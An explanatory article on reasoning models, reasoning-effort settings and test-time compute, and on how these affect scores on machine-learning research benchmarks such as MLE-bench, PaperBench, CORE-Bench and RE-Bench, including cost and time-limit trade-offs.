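# Reasoning models and test-time compute on machine learning research benchmarks

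## Reasoning models, effort settings and the benchmarks that test machine learning research

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. The chain of thought is ordinary text in which the model works through intermediate steps, checks them and sometimes abandons them. Test-time compute is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. It includes the computation used for writing the chain of thought, for longer runs and for repeated attempts.

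OpenAI released o1-preview, the model that made the approach popular, in September 2024. That year its researchers tested the model on past data-science competitions from the website Kaggle, where it won medals about twice as often as GPT-4o, the company's conventional model at the time. Scores on several tests of machine learning research have risen since then, but a newer reasoning model usually differs from its predecessor in more than its reasoning. It may also have a stronger base model, a better program running it, or more time to work. Whether a higher score can be attributed to reasoning depends on which of these factors the comparison held fixed.

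### How reinforcement learning produces long chains of thought

Conventional language models do better on hard problems when a prompt asks them to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves the chain of thought. It reports that o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rose with more of this training and with more computation per problem. The announcement does not name the base model behind o1, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview on research benchmarks comes from reasoning training. OpenAI also hides the raw chains of thought and shows users a summary that the model generates, so outsiders cannot read the raw reasoning behind a failed benchmark run.

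In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes a method for training a reasoning model. The company trained the base version of its model DeepSeek-V3 on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with one final result and programming problems with test cases. The training rewarded the model for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between two markers that separate it from the answer, but did not grade the reasoning itself.

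At every training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compared each answer with the others to the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The method clips large changes, and a penalty keeps the model close to a recent version of itself. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the question provides no training signal.

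Although this reward does not depend on length, the answers of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, grew steadily longer during training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and began to include checks, second attempts and changes of approach. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Chains of reasoning that included checks probably led to right answers more often and so received more reward. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the growth in length to the model's own adaptation alone. This slightly overstates the case, because the engineers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

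R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To train R1, the main release, DeepSeek first collected thousands of example reasoning chains in a conversational style. It then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on reasoning and other data, and the last stage also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, so comparing them isolates the effect of reasoning training better than comparing GPT-4o with o1-preview. The effect is still not fully isolated, because R1 and DeepSeek-V3 also differ in those other stages.

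### Reasoning as a setting

DeepSeek released V3 and its reasoning model, R1, separately. Alibaba's Qwen3 later combined reasoning and non-reasoning modes in one set of weights, with a switch between them. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, a 2026 survey of how developers build such controls, Raschka observes that most current language models are in effect reasoning models. Most flagship models now offer a graded control called reasoning effort, which changes how much a model reasons without changing its weights.

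Reasoning cannot be turned off in some models. According to *Reasoning*, a page in the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reject a request for no reasoning, and Claude Opus 5.5 reasons regardless of the request. Evaluators can run these models at low and high effort, but cannot compare their performance with and without reasoning.

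An effort setting works only if the model has been trained to respond to it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) briefly describes this training for two open-weight models. They were trained to respond to a keyword such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a user's text), and a higher level lengthens the average chain of thought. Other developers have disclosed more of the method, and most of them penalize length during training.

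Thinking Machines Lab, for instance, trained its model Inkling with an effort value between 0 and 1 in the system message and a cost per token that depended on that value. The company has not published the exact formula. Raschka's reconstruction of it amounts to

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda(e)\,n$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $e$ the requested effort and $\lambda(e)$ the cost per token, which falls as $e$ rises. Invented numbers show the effect. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each token costs 0.00001, then 10,000 further tokens pay for themselves only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. At a tenth of that cost, one point is enough. The model learns to stop earlier at low effort because further reasoning stops paying sooner.

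According to Raschka, Moonshot AI used a harsher rule for Kimi K3. The company estimated a token budget for each problem, and on simple checkable tasks a response that exceeded the budget received −1, whether or not its answer was correct. It first trained a version with a generous budget, then lowered the budget to produce high-effort and low-effort versions. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, then trained a single model to imitate all nine versions.

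*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) likewise reports separate specialists, each with its own length penalty and context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). For the top mode, the system prompt begins with an instruction that includes the words "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." Raschka points out that the same instruction would not have the same effect on an arbitrary model, since the behaviour comes from training. Qwen3 also allows a cruder control at run time, in which software cuts the reasoning off at a chosen number of tokens and tells the model to answer.

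These recipes teach a model to use more or less compute, but not to solve at a higher setting everything it solves at a lower one. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about length-based rewards and finds that higher effort often solves more tasks in total but fails some that lower effort solved.

### Why "high" differs between models

The effort setting "high" can mean different things for different models. One developer may tie it to a length penalty and another to a token budget. Developers also offer different numbers of levels, so evaluation software has to translate the level a user requests into one the model accepts. The table shows what Inspect sends to five 2026 models for each requested level, and what each model does when the user doesn't set one.

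| Requested effort | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 4 Argon | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | low | low | high |
| medium | medium | medium | medium | high | high |
| high | high | high | high | high | high |
| xhigh | xhigh | xhigh | high | max | high |
| max | max | max | high | max | high |
| not set | medium | high | medium | high | off |

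A chart of these five models at "xhigh" would compare two of them one step below their top setting with three at their top setting. The effort level applied also depends on how the request is sent. DeepSeek's own servers treat xhigh as high, whereas Inspect converts it to max. UK AISI adds that the servers currently run V4 Pro's low-effort requests at high effort. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, has gaps in its table of scores by effort because some models treat different settings as the same. GLM 5.3 Flash, for example, maps both low and medium onto high.

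Leaving the effort unset, as in the last row of the table, causes errors that are harder to notice. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) sent requests without an effort value and found that the GPT-5.6 models reported "medium", while Claude Fable 5's documentation gives "high" as the default. Defaults also differ between models from the same company. Inspect's documentation lists "high" for Claude Opus 5 and "medium" for Opus 5.5, so an evaluator who switches from one to the other "at default settings" also changes the effort.

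Even for a single model, an effort label does not fix the amount of reasoning. In the GPT-5.6 models, the setting is an upper limit, and the models may write no reasoning at all on a prompt that looks easy. Comparisons between effort levels are therefore safest within a single model, and comparisons across models need token counts or costs alongside the labels.

### What happens in an agent run

On a research benchmark, a model is called repeatedly by a scaffold, or harness, which is the program that gives it tools, manages its context and determines when to call it again. The scaffold first sends the task description. The model writes its reasoning and then an action, such as a shell command or a complete Python script. The scaffold executes the action, returns the output or error message, and calls the model again. This continues until the model ends the run, the scaffold stops it or the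 time limit expires. A grader then scores the resulting file or repository. The full record of reasoning, tool calls and results is called the trajectory.

Scaffolds differ in how much they leave to the model. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested three. Two of them, MLAB and OpenHands, supply general-purpose tools, and their runs tended to end early, sometimes within minutes, although the prompt asked the model to work for the full 24 hours. The third, AIDE, is built for Kaggle competitions. It keeps complete solutions in a tree and prompts the model for improvements until time runs out or the tree holds 500 solutions. AIDE's program, rather than the model, chooses which earlier solution to debug, improve or abandon next. Because AIDE keeps a run going when the model might otherwise stop, a score under AIDE does not measure the same thing as a score under OpenHands.

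### MLE-bench: competitions with a medal threshold

Teams in a Kaggle competition train models on a common dataset and submit predictions for a test set whose answers they cannot see. Chan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, screened 586 completed competitions by hand and kept 75, which include text, image and signal-processing problems. For each competition, the agent receives the description and data, a machine with one Nvidia A10 graphics processor, and 24 hours. It must submit a file of predictions from a model it has built, because the rules forbid filling in answers from its own knowledge.

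The agent can use a local server to check whether its submission file is correctly formatted, as often as it likes, but the server doesn't return a score. The agent has to estimate how well it is doing, normally by testing on part of the training data that it has held out. A submission is valid if the grader can score it, even if the predictions are poor.

The grader ranks a valid submission against the human teams on the competition's final leaderboard and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. The top 40% earn at least bronze in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999, and the top 10% in those with 1,000 or more. In a field of 2,000, an agent would have to place 200th or better for bronze and 14th or better for gold. The main reported result is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have won at least bronze. A submission one rank short of bronze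 counts the same as no submission, so a model can improve a good deal on a competition without any change in its medal rate.

The comparison with human competitors is also inexact. Kaggle often keeps its test answers private, so Chan and colleagues made new test sets from the public training data, usually using a tenth of it. Agents can use methods that appeared after a competition closed. Winning solutions are public, and a model may have been trained on them. The benchmark's checks catch only overt copying. A program compares submitted code with the leading public notebooks and disqualifies anything more than 60% similar.

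Of the 75 tasks, 22 are low complexity, 38 medium and 15 high. A task is low complexity if an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding the time to train models. The 22 low-complexity tasks make up MLE-bench Lite. A slide deck by Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, also titled *MLE-bench*, explains that the subset is more practical because its datasets take up 158 gigabytes, compared with 3.3 terabytes for the full set. Lite scores cover only the easiest tasks, so they are not comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

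### PaperBench and CORE-Bench: replication

An agent that replicates a paper has to work out from the text what to build and which experiments to run, whereas a Kaggle competition specifies the problem, the data and the measure of success in advance. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers selected as spotlights or talks at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agent receives one paper and a sheet of clarifications, and must write a code repository from scratch, including a script that reruns the paper's experiments. It may browse the web but may not look at the paper's original code. PaperBench sets no limit on time or hardware, so two published scores may come from runs that used quite different amounts of either.

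After the run ends, the evaluators copy the repository to a fresh machine and execute the script there, which separates real outputs from numbers that the agent typed in. A language model then acts as judge and checks the result against a rubric that one of the paper's authors helped to write and that the agent never sees. The rubric is a tree. Its leaves are single requirements that a submission passes or fails, 8,316 of them across the 20 papers, and they come in these types:

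- Code Development: the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of some part of the paper.
- Execution: the script actually ran a particular step on the fresh machine.
- Result Match: the outputs agree with a particular finding in the paper.

Each parent in the tree takes the weighted average of its children,

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and the value at the root is the replication score. A parent whose two children have weights 2 and 1 scores 0.67 if only the heavier one passes. The benchmark's main figure is the average over papers.

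A submission can therefore collect points for code that never ran. If the script is missing, every Execution and Result Match leaf scores zero, but the Code Development leaves can still pass. Comparing scores by leaf type can help show whether reasoning improves a model's ability to write plausible code or to make the code work. The best version of the judge reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human experts' grades, where 1 would be full agreement, so a gap of a point or two between models means little. A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips the rerun and grades only the Code Development leaves. Starace and colleagues found that its scores correlate only weakly with those of the full benchmark, which makes it a poor substitute for measuring execution.

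They excluded the authors' repositories because CORE-Bench, published by Siegel and colleagues in 2024, had already tested the use of existing research code. In CORE-Bench, the agent receives the code and data from a published paper in computer science, social science or medicine. It has to install what the code needs, run it and answer questions about the output. The hardest version leaves out the instructions for running the code. A task counts as solved only if every answer is right, and the score is the share of tasks solved. The agent does not have to design or implement a method. Most of the difficulty lies in handling software dependencies, dealing with error messages and finding the right number in a table or figure.

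### RE-Bench: research engineering with a running score

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, built RE-Bench from seven research-engineering problems. One problem is to speed up a program that runs on a graphics processor, and another is to shorten the run time of a script that fine-tunes a language model. The agent starts with working code that performs badly. In most problems, it can run the scoring program at any point within the time limit, see its score and try again.

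Raw scores come in different units, so METR rescales them. The starting code gets 0 and a reference solution by a human expert gets 1:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{y - y_{\text{start}}}{y_{\text{reference}} - y_{\text{start}}}$$

An agent that beats the expert's solution on RE-Bench scores above 1. The scale is continuous, so it captures small improvements that a medal threshold would miss. Agents can also see their score on RE-Bench and keep whatever changes raise it, whereas on MLE-bench they have to build their own estimate of progress.

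### Counting repeated attempts

The same agent can succeed on a task in one run and fail in the next, so evaluators repeat runs and report either an average or the chance of at least one success. The second measure is pass@k. Chan and colleagues compute it from $n$ recorded attempts per competition, of which $c$ won a medal:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{competitions}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

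The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts, drawn at random from the $n$, all failed. With 16 attempts and 4 medals, pass@1 is 4/16, or 25%. For two attempts the fraction is 66/120, so pass@2 is 1 − 66/120, or 45%.

pass@k relies on the true grader, which looks at all $k$ attempts after the fact and counts a success if any of them earned one. A person who wants to enter a competition has to pick one attempt using a score that is available during the run, such as accuracy on held-back training data. That procedure is best-of-k, and its success rate can match pass@k only if the choice never misses a winning attempt. The slides defend pass@k on the ground that, with an automatic metric, people can run many attempts and keep the best. This is right only as far as the metric at hand ranks attempts in the same order as the hidden test set. Human competitors on Kaggle sometimes tune their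 entries to the public leaderboard and do worse on the private one, which is why Chan and colleagues grade against the private one.

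## How extra computation enters an agent's run

An agent can use more computation on a research task in three ways. It can reason for longer before each action, take more actions within a single run, or repeat the attempt. All three draw on the same time and money, so doing more of one can leave less for the others. For example, an agent that reasons for longer before every experiment may complete fewer experiments before the deadline.

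### Longer thought, more actions and more runs

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing, an early and very simple way to make a model reason for longer. They fine-tuned a conventional model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning. At run time, whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, their software suppressed the end-of-reasoning marker and appended the word "Wait". The model then often rechecked its work and corrected mistakes. Accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two correct answers. Accuracy levelled off at six extensions, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

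A longer chain of thought does not always lead to a better answer. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on eight kinds of reasoning problem in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within 3 points of each other, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens. Unusually long answers from a given model were sometimes a sign that it was struggling.

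Taking another action differs from thinking for longer because an action returns new information. A model can list possible causes of a failed training run by reasoning, but it has to run something to find out which one is right. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) compared the two uses of computation on 62 tasks in which an agent operates websites. Prompting the agent to check its work again before finishing raised its success rate from 23% to at least 28%. Spending the same amount of computation on longer thought at each step, or on a vote among several candidate actions, added less than 3%. The five-point gain amounts to only about three tasks, however. The extra thought also came from prompting rather than reasoning training, so the experiment may understate what a reasoning model gains by thinking longer. Actions also take longer in machine learning research, where training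 a model can take hours, than on websites, where a click takes seconds.

More runs can mean independent attempts or branches of one search. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, separate these from longer thought by asking how many unfinished lines of work a procedure keeps open and when it compares them:

- Sequential scaling keeps one line of work open and spends all further computation on extending or revising it.
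- Parallel scaling completes several candidates independently, then selects one or combines them.
- Search-based scaling scores partial work along the way, continues the promising branches and drops the others.

Hariri and colleagues define these categories for text that a model generates, but they also apply to agent runs. Longer thought and more actions in one run are both sequential, and budget forcing is purely sequential. Best-of-k is parallel. Each node in AIDE's tree of solutions is a complete script, but the method is search-based because the scaffold uses scripts as starting points for others. A scaffold's rule for picking its next step is its search policy. *ML-Master* (2025), another agent for MLE-bench, has an explicit one. It searches three branches at once for 12 hours, allows up to three failed improvements in a row, and ends a sequence of repairs after three steps.

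Each procedure can fail in a different way. In a sequential run, an early misconception persists unless the model revises it. A parallel procedure can produce a correct answer and then choose a wrong one. Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 answers from a Qwen3 reasoning model for each of 120 contest mathematics questions. A single answer was correct 75.6% of the time, and at least one of the 80 was correct for 91.7% of the questions. But when they selected the answer with the highest average token log-probability, accuracy fell to 65.8%, which was worse than sampling a single answer. A search can discard the branch that would have led to the best result, and later computation can't recover it. On a Kaggle task, for example, it could discard a neural network that needs several rounds of tuning before it beats a simple model.

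### What a run costs

The bill for the model is a product of four factors:

$$\text{cost} = \text{runs} \times \text{calls per run} \times \text{tokens per call} \times \text{price per token}$$

Reasoning effort mainly changes the tokens per call, longer runs raise the number of calls, and repeated attempts raise the number of runs. Providers charge different prices for input and output tokens. For $R$ runs of $M$ calls each, with $I_j$ input and $O_j$ output tokens in call $j$, the identity becomes

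$$C = R \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left( p_{\text{in}} I_j + p_{\text{out}} O_j \right)$$

The input grows during a run because the model keeps no memory between calls. Unless the scaffold trims or summarises the record, it resends everything so far each time: the task, earlier actions and their results. If the first prompt has $S$ tokens and every turn adds $a$, total input over the run is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} I_j = MS + a\,\frac{M(M-1)}{2}$$

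With invented values of 5,000 tokens for $S$ and 1,000 for $a$, a run of 50 calls processes about 1.5 million input tokens and a run of 100 calls about 5.5 million, so doubling the calls nearly quadruples the input. If the scaffold keeps the reasoning in the record, longer reasoning also increases $a$, and the user pays for the same tokens once as output and again as input in every later call.

*TurnCost* (2026) reports that coding agents' runs had median lengths of 60 to 134 turns, depending on the model and scaffold, while the median tool output was only 118 to 286 tokens. In automated machine learning experiments, *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) compared an agent that re-read its history at every iteration with one that kept its state. On one task, the agent that re-read its history used 1.25 million tokens and the other used 627,000.

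Caching reduces the price of this repetition because providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if it is identical to that of the previous prompt. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) points out that when a scaffold shortens an early turn to save space, the provider bills that turn and everything after it at the full rate in the next call. Deleting old text can also change what the agent does next, so the token accounting in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) counts any additional calls against the savings.

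The physics agent in *QuantumMatterExplorer* (2026), running on a GPT-5.6 model at low effort, used an average of 10 million input tokens and 69,000 output tokens over 163 calls. Each study cost between $0.23 and $1.05, depending on how much of the input qualified for the cached price, and output accounted for about 4 cents of that. Doubling the output would have added 4% to the higher figure and 18% to the lower one, not counting any effect on later input. Output makes up a larger share of the cost at higher effort settings.

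Published costs therefore depend on how caching is priced. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 36 long optimisation tasks and priced all input without the cache discount. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $89.90 per task, with a best-of-three score of 0.790 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.5 cost $16.50, with a score of 0.772. Both would cost less with the discount, and the ratio between their costs could change.

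The identity also leaves out the computation used to evaluate candidates. Hariri and colleagues include it, counting what is used to score candidates, control the procedure and make the final choice. In machine learning research, the experiments also need graphics processors, which can cost more than the tokens. Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting elapsed time separately because it doesn't always rise with cost. For example, four parallel runs on four machines cost four times as much as one run but take about as long.

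### Thinking under a time limit

Suppose an agent alternates between thinking and running an experiment, and does only one of them at a time. Each cycle takes $t_{\text{think}} + t_{\text{exp}}$, so within a time limit $T$ it completes

$$N = \frac{T}{t_{\text{think}} + t_{\text{exp}}}$$

experiments. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, start from the same sum of model time and tool time. They note that when tools take much longer than the model, $N$ is close to $T/t_{\text{exp}}$ and thinking time hardly matters.

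The table shows this for a hypothetical agent with MLE-bench's 24-hour limit, whose thinking time rises from 1 to 5 minutes per experiment. The last column shows how much more each experiment would have to contribute, on average, to make up for running fewer experiments.

| Length of one experiment | Experiments with 1 minute of thought | Experiments with 5 minutes of thought | Reduction | Improvement per experiment needed to break even |
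|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 46 | 41 | 11% | 13% |
| 5 minutes | 240 | 144 | 40% | 67% |
| 1 minute | 720 | 240 | 67% | 200% |

Four minutes of thought adds proportionally much more time to a short training run than to a long one. The break-even figures are based on the assumption that every experiment is equally useful. In practice the 700th experiment probably adds less than the 10th, so the true thresholds are lower, particularly in the bottom row.

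Ma and colleagues tested a version of this trade-off by giving Qwen3 models of six sizes the same time budget in text adventure games, where they could set the delay after each action. In the game Detective, with no delay and a budget of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models because it took more turns. With a delay of about 50 seconds per action, all sizes took a similar number of turns and the largest model won in all four games. The study varied model size rather than length of thought, so it is indirect evidence about effort settings, but longer thought would also leave time for fewer turns.

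Most research agents in 2026 fall between the extremes. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measured runs with a fixed time budget and found that executing tools took 54% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Doubling the model's own time would reduce the number of steps that fit in the budget by 32% when tools take 54% of the time, and by 21% when they take 73%. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), where agents train other models, waiting for training and grading took 35% to 95% of elapsed time. The split depends on both the model and the hardware serving it. In *QuantumMatterExplorer*, inference took 61% of the time for a locally run Qwen model and 29% for GPT-5.6 at low effort.

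Higher reasoning effort should therefore be most likely to help where training runs are long, as on the MLE-bench competitions with large datasets. It should be less likely to help on competitions with small datasets, or on RE-Bench problems where the agent can test a change quickly, because a model that thinks briefly and tries many things may match or beat one that thinks for longer.

The prediction holds only if a time limit stops the run, so it does not apply to PaperBench, which has no time limit, or to the MLE-bench runs that agents ended early. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent 100 executions of the task's validation command and does not count model calls, so longer reasoning never reduces the number of experiments an agent can run. *ResearchGym* (2026) caps runs at 12 hours and $10 of model use, so an expensive chain of thought can end a run with hours remaining.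 The same effort setting could look good on one of these benchmarks and poor on another purely because they limit runs differently.

Some agents reason while a training job runs in the background, so part of their thinking adds no time to the run. Others use reasoning to shorten their experiments, for instance by trying an idea on a small sample before a full training run.

### How planning, debugging and exploration would show in the data

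If longer reasoning raises a score, it may do so through better planning, better debugging or wider exploration. Each of the three channels of computation can contribute to all of these. For example, a longer chain of thought may improve the choice of method or the diagnosis of an error, and an additional action may repair old code or try a new approach. To tell these gains apart, evaluators have to define each one by events in the agent's trajectory.

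Planning covers the decisions an agent makes before it has results to react to, mainly which approach to take and how to test it. Better planning should raise the score of the first draft and make the agent more likely to start with an approach that suits the problem. Li and colleagues report a related measure, the share of a run's best score that the first evaluated version had already reached. This share was 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 45% for GPT-5.5, although their best scores were close, at 0.667 and 0.680. The gap suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro planned much better, but some of its strong start may have come from repairs made before the first evaluation, because it compiled or built its code about 7.5 times per evaluated version, against 0.5 times for GPT-5.5. Testing planning alone would require scoring the first draft before the agent receives any feedback.

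Debugging means making a chosen approach run correctly, including responding to error messages and to changes that lower the score. Better debugging should raise the share of valid submissions on MLE-bench and the number of Execution requirements passed on PaperBench. Recovery is a more specific sign, because a valid submission may come from code that worked the first time. It can be measured by how often a working version follows an error and how many steps that takes. Li and colleagues score recovery after a drop in performance by how much of the loss the agent regains and how quickly. Claude Opus 4.7 received 71% of the possible credit and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. Gemini's score rests on little evidence, because it averaged only 2.5 evaluated versions per run, against 11.6 for Opus 4.7, and so had few setbacks to recover from.

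Benchmarks differ in how much room they leave for this kind of gain. The model-development tasks in the same study already averaged 0.985 out of 1 for delivering working code, so better debugging could hardly raise that score. The tasks in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming graphics processors, averaged 0.850, leaving more room for improvement.

Exploration is the number and variety of approaches an agent tries. Counting attempts is not enough, because 20 attempts may all tune the same model. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) uses a language model to label the change between consecutive attempts at a Kaggle task. The label is "refine" if, for example, the agent adds features to a decision-tree model, and "abandon" if it replaces that model with a neural network. A third label, "regress", marks a return towards a conventional human solution. Zou and colleagues instead convert each version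 of the code into a numerical representation, group similar versions and divide the number of groups by the number of valid steps. That ratio can fall just because an agent completes more valid steps, so the number of groups matters too.

Across 324 runs of six scaffolds, all using GPT-5.4, Zou and colleagues found essentially no correlation (+0.01) between how widely an agent explored, measured by their variety ratio, and its final improvement. Runs that first beat the baseline earlier tended to end with better results (a correlation of −0.29 between the step of the first improvement and the final result). These correlations pool 18 tasks, some of which allow far larger improvements than others, so the second may partly reflect easy tasks rather than good agents.

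One improvement can produce several of these signs. An agent that plans a simpler solution will probably hit fewer errors, which raises its share of valid outputs even if its debugging is no better. Better debugging gives an agent more results to learn from. Suppose the hypothetical agent above starts 46 half-hour experiments and 40% of them fail after using their full time, leaving about 28 scores. If better debugging halves the failure rate, the agent obtains about 37, and it may try more approaches even though its search policy has not changed. Wider exploration can also be mistaken for planning, because an evaluator who sees only the final submission cannot tell whether the agent chose the approach at the start or found it on the thirtieth attempt.

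An agent with a higher share of valid steps can also rank lower. Among the scaffolds that Zou and colleagues compared, AIDE had the highest share of valid steps, at 89%, but came third, while a tree-search agent called The AI Scientist v2 had the lowest, at 73%, and came first. An agent that attempts harder changes may fail more often and still do better, so a lower share of valid steps at high effort would not prove that reasoning had made debugging worse.

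Separating the three gains requires comparisons that start from the same point. Evaluators can test planning by comparing first drafts written before any feedback, debugging by giving each setting the same broken program, and exploration by counting approaches over an equal number of valid attempts. Li and colleagues studied memory in a similar way. They stopped runs near the midpoint, continued each from the same solution with and without the agent's earlier experience, and compared the next version it produced. Retaining the experience improved that version by 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. The same method would work for reasoning effort if low and high settings continued from the same half-finished solution.

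## Kaggle-style engineering: scores with and without reasoning training

MLE-bench, released in October 2024, was the first large test of a reasoning model on machine learning engineering. Chan and colleagues ran four models on all 75 competitions using AIDE, a scaffold that searches a tree of solutions. Each attempt had 24 hours and one A10 GPU. The only reasoning model, o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of its attempts, against 8.7% for GPT-4o, 7.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. Scores have risen a great deal since then, but most later scores also reflect a different scaffold, different hardware or a smaller set of competitions.

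### o1-preview against GPT-4o

Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview on the 75 competitions 16 times and GPT-4o 36 times, for 1,200 and 2,700 attempts. The standard errors were 1.1 and 0.5 points, respectively. The 8.2-point gap between their scores is almost seven times its own standard error, so variation between runs cannot explain it. The other two models had three runs each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's standard error was 1.8 points, so its score is indistinguishable from GPT-4o's.

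The size of the gap depended on the difficulty of the competition. On the 22 low-complexity competitions, o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of attempts and GPT-4o in 19.0%. The rates were 8.8% and 3.2% at medium complexity, and 10.0% and 5.6% at high complexity. Weighting each difference by the number of competitions gives

$$\tfrac{22}{75}(15.3) + \tfrac{38}{75}(5.6) + \tfrac{15}{75}(4.4) \approx 4.5 + 2.8 + 0.9 = 8.2$$

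More than half of the gain therefore comes from the easiest competitions, although the largest relative improvement, almost threefold, was at medium complexity.

Problem type mattered even more. The medal rates for o1-preview and GPT-4o were 11.7% and 1.2% on text classification, 17.9% and 8.7% on image classification, and 18.9% and 18.8% on tabular data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama also had similar rates on tabular data, at 20.0% and 17.5%. This suggests that a standard recipe is enough to medal in some tabular competitions and that nothing these models tried works in the rest. The 19 categories average only about four competitions each, so the figures for each category are rough.

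o1-preview won more medals of every kind than GPT-4o, but gold made up nearly the same share of each model's medals (56% for o1-preview and 57% for GPT-4o).

One pass through the 75 competitions with o1-preview used an average of 127.5 million input tokens and 15.0 million output tokens, or about 1.7 million and 200,000 per competition. Chan and colleagues report no token counts for GPT-4o, so the two models can't be compared on medals per token. A full pass can also take up to 1,800 GPU-hours.

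### What the comparison holds fixed

The competitions, scaffold, hardware and time limit were the same for both models. AIDE also calls a second model to parse the results of each script. Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o for that step in every run, including those in which the reasoning model, o1-preview, wrote and repaired the code. They expected this to have little effect because the step is mostly formatting.

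The two models had equal time, though not necessarily equal computation. o1-preview's 8.2-point lead therefore already accounts for any experiments it gave up by thinking for longer.

The models in this comparison may differ in more than reasoning training. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the o1 models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. All of that could help on Kaggle, but newer data or more training on code in o1-preview's undisclosed base model could account for part of the gap. Medal rates varied widely even among the conventional models, with GPT-4o's nearly three times Llama's. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came from different companies, scored about the same, and o1-preview scored about twice as high as either. Reasoning training is the most obvious explanation for a jump of that size,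 but the experiment does not show how many of the 8.2 points it accounts for.

The experiment also doesn't show how large the gap would be in another scaffold. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, so changing GPT-4o's scaffold made at least as much difference as changing the model within AIDE.

### DeepSeek-R1 in three scaffolds

DeepSeek-R1's results make it less likely that o1-preview's advantage was peculiar to OpenAI's training. *AutoMLGen* (Du, Yan et al., 2025) lists a single run of R1 in AIDE, with the same 24-hour limit, that won medals in 11 of 75 competitions (14.7%). o1-preview's standard error over 16 runs implies that single runs typically differ from the average by about 4 points. If R1 varied as much, its true medal rate could be close to either o1-preview's or GPT-4o's. R1 also beat the median human team in 34.6% of competitions,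 compared with 29.4% for o1-preview and 14.4% for GPT-4o. Its lead over GPT-4o on this measure is too large to attribute to one lucky run, so R1 was probably better than GPT-4o at these tasks. The table has no result for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model and would be the natural control.

The same table shows R1 doing far better in newer scaffolds. Its medal rate was 29.3% in ML-Master and 36.4% in AutoMLGen, both with 12 hours instead of 24. The main differences from AIDE are that AutoMLGen gives the model notes on which methods suit which kind of data, lets one branch of the search use parts of solutions from other branches, and combines the best solutions near the end. o1-preview's medal rate also rose, from 16.9% in AIDE to 22.4% in another scaffold, R&D-Agent.

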